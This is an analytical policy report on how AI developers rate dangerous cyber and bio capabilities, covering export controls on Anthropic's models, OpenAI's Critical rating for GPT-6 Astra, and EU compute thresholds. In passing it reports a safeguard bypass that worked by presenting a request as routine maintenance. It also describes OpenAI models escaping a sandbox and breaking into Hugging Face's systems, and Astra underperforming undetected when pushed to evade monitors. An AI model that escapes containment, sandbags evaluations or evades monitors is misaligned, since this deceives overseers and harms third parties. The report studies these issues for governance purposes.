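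The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. But Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of use, and people searching that hard with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI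 concluded that the model's advantage here was probably in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws mattered.

### The shutdown of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had safeguards that Anthropic considered strong enough for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government about the launch several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

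Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that his researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Jassy mentioned it on a call arranged for another purpose. Officials urged him to speak to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the bypass.

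On Friday 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Axios' source at the company said the government gave no details of the threat, while an official said the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm. It required a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, and the rule also covered its own foreign employees. By about 10 pm it had shut both models down for everyone.

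The Commerce Department often sends companies private letters of this kind to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this one unprecedented in breadth. The letter relied partly on a power to stop technology reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied to citizens of every foreign country. Since 2009, the department had also issued opinions that remote access to cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

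### How much Amazon's report mattered

Anthropic had already said in April what this kind of model could do, so Amazon's researchers had not uncovered a hidden ability. The dispute was over whether Fable 5's safeguards kept customers from using that ability. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, to review the report. According to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), she found that the researchers had got past a refusal by presenting their request as routine maintenance. Moussouris argued that defenders need this kind of help and that blocking it would make the model worse for them.

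Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw in one case, and that all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was not a neutral tester, but about 100 security professionals made a similar point in an open letter, and others could repeat the comparison.

The report was probably the trigger for the export controls, not the main cause. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. At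 least five other companies called officials on 11 and 12 June. Officials also disliked Anthropic's response. One blamed its "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and a source told Axios the government would not have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access.

A third party can therefore trigger a designation, at least when officials are already worried. This should make it harder for developers to hide a danger, since customers, investors and rivals can all raise p, the chance that the authority finds out. Amazon was partly credible because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a shutdown. But it also builds competing models, and Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

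The larger problem is that the government imposed the controls within about a day of Jassy's call, with no published standard for how serious a bypass has to be. If outsiders' reports get honest developers shut down as often as dishonest ones, the reports give developers no reason to be honest. Anthropic has since proposed a standard, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it permits, how little effort it needs and how easily people can learn it. Amazon's technique would probably score low for what it adds to existing tools and high for how little effort it needs. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh the scores, and a developer scoring a bypass of its own model has an interest in the result.

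### The terms for lifting the controls

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations but kept the controls on Fable 5. For several days, nobody could use Fable 5, even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. This makes some sense because the government knew who the Mythos 5 users were.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after more than 18 days offline. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports, from a letter seen by Reuters, that Anthropic also agreed to look for and deal with security risks,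 to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed.

Anthropic's list of commitments went further. It promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and said its staff would help the testers. It also offered computing power for government research and advance copies of its reports on threats. Early access is voluntary under the executive order, but Anthropic now risks another shutdown if it stops cooperating. The company asked for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers. It had favoured regulation for years, but it also had a new commercial reason to want its rivals under the same rules.

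### Was the warning a sales pitch?

David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for the government's alarm. On a podcast quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), Sacks said that Amodei came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks granted that the warning had some truth to it. Months before Mythos, he had accused the company of "fear-mongering" to get regulators to write rules that would suit it.

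His complaint is somewhat persuasive when applied to June. A company that tells officials it has built something like a weapon should expect a strong reaction when it sells a version to the public two months later, with safeguards it admits are imperfect. The warning also gave officials a standard for judging other models. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration.

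Others doubted the danger itself, and Small (2026) reported three days after the April announcement that critics saw it as a marketing ploy. Some of their best support came later from Anthropic's defenders, in an open letter against the export controls organised by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos. The letter described Mythos-class models as good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". If that is right, Anthropic exaggerated its lead in April. But the signatories had a reason to understate that lead because they wanted the models back, and Anthropic had had its own reason to overstate it. Epoch AI's index suggests that the letter understated the models' lead in exploiting flaws.

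OpenAI faced the same accusation in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could write fluent paragraphs, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers thought that OpenAI had been seeking publicity, and GPT-2 looks harmless today. That case does not tell us much about Mythos, because it was hard to test in advance what people might do with convincing text, whereas AISI could directly check Anthropic's claim that its model could break into software.

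Anthropic's supporters also had a practical case for the restricted release, which the developer Simon Willison found persuasive on the day of the announcement (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Landolt and colleagues model a version of it as a game. An attacker needs only a working exploit, but a defender has to write, test and distribute a fix, then wait for people to install it. The attacker keeps this advantage if both sides get a new model on the same day, but early access gives defenders time to catch up. They calculate that early access for defenders is the best policy for both the defenders and the AI company. But they count the defenders' welfare as part of the company's payoff, so their result does not explain what a company that cared only about profit would do.

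### Does withholding a model prove anything?

Anthropic's lost sales are weaker evidence that it believes its own warning than they seem. Its defenders argue that a company would not turn away customers for the sake of a press release. Anthropic has not published an estimate of those sales, but a hypothetical example shows the weakness in this argument.

Suppose a company can gain publicity worth $100 million by withholding a model as too dangerous, if people believe the claim. Withholding a weak model that would have earned $50 million leaves the company $50 million ahead. Withholding a strong model that would have earned $500 million leaves it $400 million behind, so a company has more reason to withhold the weak model.

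Economists call a sacrifice that reveals hidden quality a signal. A signal is convincing when the sacrifice is smaller for those who have the quality, as a hard exam is easier for able students. Withholding a model works the other way round, since a developer with a better model gives up more sales. GPT-2 was an extreme case, because OpenAI was not yet selling access to its models and gave up almost no revenue.

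Withholding a weak model brings publicity only while some companies with strong models withhold theirs too. If only companies with weak models did it, people would eventually notice and the publicity would disappear. A company with a strong model might withhold it because it expects misuse to cost it more than $400 million. An outsider then can't tell from the withholding whether a company's model is strong or weak.

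A company also gives up less if it only postpones its sales. At $500 million a year, a two-month delay costs about $83 million, which is less than the publicity is worth, although it costs more if customers settle on a rival in the meantime. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. *Behold Mythos!* lists Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Glasswing participants paid two and a half times that for the restricted model once they had used their free credits.

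Outside testing makes withholding a weak model less profitable. If a test exposes a weak model with probability q, and exposure destroys the publicity, the company with the weak model expects (1 − q) × $100 million from withholding and still gives up $50 million in sales. When q is above one half, withholding loses money even without a fine. The company with the strong model passes the test and keeps its publicity.

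For this reason, AISI's results are much better evidence about Mythos than Anthropic's decision to restrict it. Anthropic also took a risk by giving the model to dozens of outside organisations, any of which could have reported that it was no better than their existing tools. But partners who received free credits had some reason not to criticise the model.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the value of a low rating

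Two weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI found that a developer may gain little by rating its model below the top level. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, said the model did not reach Critical, the highest level on the company's scale. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol had found flaws and pieces of exploits but had not built a complete working attack on its own. The government still asked for a limited release. Only about 20 customers got access at first, all with the administration's approval, according to AsiaOne. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published the next day, gave the model a cyber rating of High, one level below Critical.

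The government and OpenAI may have been using different thresholds. Officials had named Mythos as theirs two weeks earlier. In the same post that rated Sol below Critical, OpenAI advertised Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third of the output tokens. This comparison would have appealed to customers, but it may have mattered more to officials than the rating did.

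If the government restricts models regardless of how their developers rate them, a developer gains less by understating the danger. Suppose that a limited release costs a developer $50 million and that the government asks for one 90 percent of the time when the developer rates its model Critical. If a lower rating reduces that to 20 percent, it saves the developer $35 million on average. If the government still asks 80 percent of the time, the lower rating saves only $5 million, and the developer has little reason to sandbag to protect a launch date.

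Honest low ratings also lose value, so a developer has less reason to pay for the thorough testing that supports them. A developer that expects restrictions whatever its rating may as well take the prestige of a higher one. Designation adds fewer burdens when most of them arrive with or without it, while some of its benefits remain. This raises v, the net value of designation, and makes inflating a rating more tempting.

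One launch is not enough to establish a pattern. OpenAI had shown officials the model's capabilities beforehand, so the officials may have had their own good reasons for caution, and a 12-day delay was mild compared with what happened to Anthropic. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that by mid-July the government was deciding which organisations could use the two companies' restricted models. A developer that accepts a high rating in order to choose its own first customers may therefore find that officials choose them instead.

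## OpenAI's rating of its own model as Critical

Four weeks after it rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, OpenAI announced that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might be Critical. The company was applying its own policy and ran most of the tests itself. It could probably have kept Astra at High for some time before any outsider could prove the rating wrong.

### What High and Critical require

The original version of OpenAI's policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dates from December 2023. Under it, the company scored each model with safeguards in place. It could release only models that scored "medium" or below, and continue developing only those that scored "high" or below.

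In April 2025 OpenAI cut the scale to two levels, High and Critical. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. A model is High for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by finding and exploiting useful flaws automatically. To be Critical, it must be able to attack hardened targets without human help.

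OpenAI may not release a model rated High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a model rated Critical, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires such safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. A committee of OpenAI's safety leaders reviews the safeguards and advises the company's leadership, which makes the final decision. According to the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 version did not yet specify how OpenAI would respond to a Critical rating. In August 2026, OpenAI therefore had to work out much of what its top rating required while a model was waiting to launch.

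The 2025 change gave OpenAI less reason to understate a model's rating. Under the original rules, OpenAI could launch a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, so a company in a hurry had a reason to argue for that score. OpenAI now rates capability separately, so it can acknowledge that a model is Critical and still release it. The pressure to launch now gives it a reason to argue that the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI makes that judgement too, and outsiders find it harder to check than a test score because it depends on what future attackers will try.

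### From "cannot rule out" to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, stronger encryption of the model's weights and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent, even in training. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

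Three days later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted model for defenders. It also expanded Daybreak, its access programme for approved security users, into two tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, and Daybreak Red as access to GPT-5.6-Cyber for more advanced work.

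On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had been holding back. It designated Astra Critical on 1 September and released the model on 3 September. Organisations in the Daybreak programme got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days. Even the Daybreak organisations started with the full cyber safeguards. OpenAI gave the strongest cyber functions to a small group of "alpha testers" who protect critical infrastructure. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reports that the group included the US government and that OpenAI declined to name the other members.

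### Did Astra meet the definition?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives results from several automated tests. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code, Astra solved 99.2 percent of the challenges within four tries, against 68.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra broke 10 of the 22 targets that OpenAI modelled on its own internal software, and Sol broke one. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn 869 known flaws into working attacks.

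The system card also shows why OpenAI distrusted Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, Astra could not build an attack from the flaw it had been given, but then recalled a different flaw from a later year and used it to take control of the program. Astra still showed skill, but the benchmark could not separate that skill from memory.

None of these tests directly addresses the Critical definition, which concerns unknown flaws in well-defended systems. OpenAI's experts therefore had Astra attack a widely used browser and a hardened operating system. They gave it the source code, standard tools and a goal, and let it run up to 64 subagents. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another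 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

The security firm Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, found a large improvement but put the upper limit of the model's abilities lower than OpenAI did. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 39 percent of the hard challenges and none of the seven in the top "Elite" group. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra did successfully attack a browser in these tests, but only with the browser's sandbox, a key layer of protection, switched off.

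A model can meet the definition by producing working exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI described only two successes of its own against hardened targets, which falls short of "many". Its public summary of the rating refers more loosely to "many well-protected systems". The company may have had other evidence that it could not publish, and a model can also qualify by carrying out new kinds of attack. But on the public evidence available in September, Astra was a borderline case to which OpenAI gave the higher rating. That choice is consistent with either caution or a desire for the designation.

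### What the rating cost and what it brought

OpenAI has not said how much of the delay came from the rating. A spokesperson told Forlini that the release was delayed by "a certain number of weeks", partly because everything stopped after the Hugging Face incident in July, when OpenAI models under test escaped their sandbox and broke into that company's systems. OpenAI took 27 days to get from "cannot rule out" to release, so the rating can account for about four weeks of delay at most.

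OpenAI lost some ordinary customers by restricting Astra, but the restrictions made approved access more valuable. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4 percent of tasks that involved building a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is serious. With Daybreak Blue access, Astra completed 92 percent. On authorised practice attacks, the figure rose from 7.4 to 76.9 percent. A security company that needs Astra for this work has to apply to OpenAI for access.

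Many companies want the model. Axios reported that the leading models often refused cybersecurity defenders' requests. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* names IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Accenture among the partners in the August expansion. Forlini writes that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a crucial revenue stream and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer.

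Very little of this demand counts towards v, the net value of designation, because OpenAI could already sell restricted access to models rated only High. GPT-5.6 Sol had that lower rating, and Daybreak Blue raised its completion of the same exploit tasks from 5 to 90 percent. The Critical rating mainly added attention. Axios had the August announcement first. According to its article *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that Astra might mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence. That was easier to believe of a model with a rating that no other had received before.

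### Why the two days matter

A sceptic can point out that OpenAI's most serious warning delayed the launch by only two days. If a company can give a model the highest danger rating and release it the same week, the rating looks more like advertising than restraint. OpenAI's defenders can reply that the company had treated Astra as possibly Critical since 7 August and had already built the safeguards by September.

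The dates partly support both sides, because the rating's net value changed during August. Suppose the precautions cost $60 million and the attention is worth $20 million. On 7 August, before OpenAI has spent anything, the rating's net value is minus $40 million. By 1 September, the company has paid for the precautions and can't recover the money by choosing a lower rating, so only the $20 million benefit still matters. In reality, OpenAI has to keep paying for monitoring after launch, but most of the delay was over.

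The August statement is therefore better evidence of good faith than the September designation. OpenAI accepted restrictions on its own research while it was still unsure, when it could have kept testing and said nothing. By September, it would have gained little by choosing High instead. A developer that wants others to believe its rating is honest should announce its doubts early, while doing so still requires a sacrifice.

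### The UK test in December

On 1 December, three months after the release, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published an outside check, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had tested Astra and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The paper describes it as AISI's hardest test network, one of several built after Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed an easier one in April. Specialists had reviewed Zero Energy's security design, and AISI planted no route into it, so a model had to find one the designers had missed.

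GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. AISI gave the model's median cost as $168.

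AISI ran the tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so the results describe the model's ability rather than what an ordinary customer could do with it. A real company with alert staff would be harder to attack, because no security team was watching the test network and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts are unlikely to be luck. If its true success rate under these conditions were below 78 percent, it would win 12 independent attempts in a row less than 5 percent of the time.

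AISI concluded that the results support the Critical rating for both models. The results mostly concern the part of the definition about carrying out a new attack on a hardened target from a broad goal, where OpenAI's published evidence had been weakest. The two models rated Critical succeeded every time and the one rated High never did, which matches OpenAI's ratings. These results make it hard to argue that OpenAI inflated Astra's rating, although a test on one simulated network cannot show that the model can break into many real systems.

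At the median cost, 12 attempts come to about $2,000, which matters to anyone designing a check on developers. Building the network cost AISI far more, but AISI can reuse it. An outside tester's main difficulty is getting a version of the model without safeguards, which only the developer can supply.

### How a company can rate its model too low

Astra's attack on the browser shows how much test results depend on elicitation. The model first succeeded after 29 hours, so a company that stopped the test after a day could have truthfully reported a failure. AISI's April results for Mythos Preview and its rivals plot how many steps of an attack each model completed as it used more tokens, up to 100 million. A single score taken after relatively few tokens can make a strong model look ordinary. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that its results are a lower bound and that more prompting, training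 or time might reveal greater capability.

Safety training can also lower a score by making a model refuse questions. OpenAI gave Astra a 60-question test on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, with 80 percent as the level of concern. Astra scored 63.3 percent, or 90 percent when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. Those percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 errors. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio leaves refused questions out when it scores its own tests, which here would give 38 out of 44, or 86 percent. Both adjusted scores are above the level of concern, so a company that wanted a low rating would only have to report the raw score, which is well below it.

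Researchers have shown that models can be made to score low selectively on dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected when pushed to evade its monitors.

When a model scores near a threshold, its rating also depends on where the company set that threshold. OpenAI used four tests to decide whether Astra was Critical in biology, and Astra fell short on all of them. One test asks a model to predict how well variants of a virus shell will package, and Astra scored 0.528 against a preliminary threshold of 0.600. The other three tests were new. OpenAI set their thresholds after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admitted that doing so was difficult. It published those thresholds in the same document as Astra's scores, so outsiders could not confirm that it had chosen them before seeing the results. Nothing suggests that OpenAI changed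 the thresholds to fit the results, and Astra was far below them on two of the new tests. But a company with a borderline model and a launch date would have ample opportunity to do so.

A company can also change what a rating means. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it said it would consider releasing even a model that posed a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, as Fortune (2025) reported. On 18 August 2026, while it was still assessing Astra, the company said it was rewriting the framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI judged Astra by the definition it had published in 2025, so the rewriting did not change this rating, though it could change the next one.

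Few companies have rules that would prevent this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Some had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. The scores measure written promises, so a careful company with a vague document could score badly.

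A court would also find it hard to tell whether a company had broken a vague promise. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The maximum is far below the $240 million fine needed to motivate honesty in the example at the start of this report. A company that expects only the California fine has little financial reason to rate its model honestly, and some reason to write a policy that commits it to very little.

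### Ratings made as a precaution

Companies have sometimes chosen the higher rating because they could not justify the lower one. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology even though two of the three tests on which it reached the threshold may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI said laboratory studies might eventually change this conclusion. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

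A precautionary rating makes sense because wrongly treating a model as Critical would cost much less than wrongly treating it as ordinary. Suppose that unnecessary precautions would cost $50 million and that treating a Critical model as ordinary would cause $1 billion in expected harm. Precaution is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is Critical exceeds 50/(50 + 1,000), or about 5 percent. But most of the harm would fall on other people. A developer that expected to bear only $100 million of it and considered only its own interests would wait until the chance reached about 33 percent.

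"Cannot rule out" could describe either level of doubt. OpenAI did not publish a probability in August, so outsiders cannot tell how cautious it was. The phrase also carries little risk for a company that wants to exaggerate. If later tests had put Astra at High, they would not have contradicted the August statement, so q, the chance of catching an exaggerator, would have been close to zero. The statement was credible because OpenAI also paused work. A company that says it cannot rule out a danger but changes nothing about its research gives outsiders much less reason to believe it.

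### Other companies' thresholds

OpenAI's main rivals have no equivalent to Astra's rating. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared three companies' cyber thresholds as they stood in July.

| Company and level | What puts a model over the threshold | What the company has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | It automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | The model's ability |
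| OpenAI, Critical | It builds zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, without human help | The model's ability |
| Google DeepMind, single level | It helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | The extra harm |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold since February 2026 | Not applicable |

Anthropic's earlier policy had described cyber attacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold undecided, and the February version dropped the category. Anthropic therefore withheld Mythos Preview two months later at its own discretion, since no cyber threshold in its policy required it to. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar ability, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, but OpenAI rated no model above High until Astra. Buyers who compared the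 two companies' announcements would have thought the models differed in ability much more than they did.

Anterola and colleagues consider OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's single level close enough to make a common minimum possible. Still, a model that automates attacks could count as High at OpenAI but fall below Google DeepMind's level, if Google DeepMind concluded that criminals with existing tools would have done nearly as much damage without it. That conclusion requires estimating what would have happened without the model, which gives a developer more room for argument than testing whether an attack works.

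One proposal would convert every threshold into expected harm, which is the number of attacks per year times the chance that each succeeds times the damage per success. It would then scale the extra harm from the model up or down according to who can use it. Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million. If a publicly available model doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3 percent, the expected harm rises to $300 million, $200 million of which is extra harm from the model. If restricting the model to approved users cuts its effect by 90 percent, the extra harm falls to $20 million.

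The figures needed for a real calculation are poor. Anterola and colleagues estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose many of their other values as illustrations. A developer could easily pick assumptions that put its model below the threshold.

But their approach would give developers less reason to understate what a model can do. If the common threshold were $100 million, the developer in this example could get below it by limiting access to the model. OpenAI's Critical level depends only on ability, so limiting access to Astra could not lower its rating.

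## Compute thresholds in the EU and California

OpenAI has to test a model before rating it Critical. The European Union and California instead start with the amount of compute used in training, which a developer can estimate before training begins and cannot lower by testing the model less thoroughly. But the developer also decides how much compute to use, so it can plan a model that uses slightly less than the threshold.

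### How the EU classifies a model

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model gets this label if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can change this figure itself, and its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the figure as under review.

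Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the high-impact condition, or of learning that its model will meet it. A company that has reserved the chips for a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations already knows its model will meet the condition, so its two weeks can run out before training ends. The duty to notify depends on high-impact capabilities, which a model is presumed to have if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. A developer that stays below that threshold avoids the presumption, but it must still notify the Commission if its model is as capable as the best in the world.

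When it gives notice, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It has to prove this, or the model keeps the label. A low test score helps at this stage, because the developer wants to show that its model is less capable than its compute suggests, and it will probably rely on its own tests. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, warn that developers could "benchmark shop", choosing tests on which their models look ordinary. They also cite research in which a fine-tuned model hit target scores on a test when the prompt contained a password.

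The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, after a formal alert from its panel of independent scientists, or when it discovers that a developer failed to report the model. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, autonomy and number of users. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, note that the Act presumes a high market impact once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. They argue that a popular model can spread its biases widely even if it is far from the frontier, so a model labelled for its reach need not have any dangerous capability.

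A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for reassessment after six months. It must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision, and if the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. One new reason could be that better models have appeared, since the Act compares each model with the most advanced ones. But by the time a developer wins its case, few customers may still want the model, because newer ones can arrive well within six months. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra about two months after the broad release of GPT-5.6.

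### What the EU label costs

According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), the developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, test it against simulated attacks, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* gives the same two figures. A company with €10 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €300 million, and one with €100 million up to €15 million. The Commission can also restrict a model or take it off the market. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 that it could recall models "in extreme cases", as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

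The label brings few of the benefits that OpenAI got from Astra's Critical rating. The label is meant to cover every leading model, so it does not set any of them apart, and it brings no special customers. The net value of designation, v, is therefore probably negative for most developers. It may be only slightly negative for a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which already tests its models and would bear most of the cost anyway.

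Developers of open models lose more from designation, because the Act exempts them from some paperwork if they publish the weights under a free licence, and a designated model loses that exemption. Publishing a model's weights therefore does not prevent designation in the EU, although it can under the US framework.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. It had apparently not done so by early December 2026, and it had not publicly named a developer that had notified a model, contested the label or had a model designated. Some developers have probably notified models in private. The Commission said that since August 2025 its AI Office, which supervises the developers, had received information from them and discussed how they handle systemic risks. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining enforcement powers, the office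 sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions, so the office must have some idea who they are.

Without the list, customers and rivals cannot tell whether a developer has left a model out, so they cannot report the omission. This lowers p, the chance that the authority catches a developer hiding a model.

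### How small a change avoids the presumption

A common estimate of training compute is:

**operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10^25? |
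|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9.00 × 10^24 | No |
| 100 billion | 16.6 trillion | 9.96 × 10^24 | No |
| 100 billion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 98 billion | 17 trillion | 9.996 × 10^24 | No |

A developer that planned to train 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens can avoid the presumption by cutting the tokens by 2.4 percent or the parameters by 2 percent. Customers would probably not notice either change. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only the parameters in use. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time could train on 33 trillion tokens and stay below the threshold, at 9.9 × 10^24.

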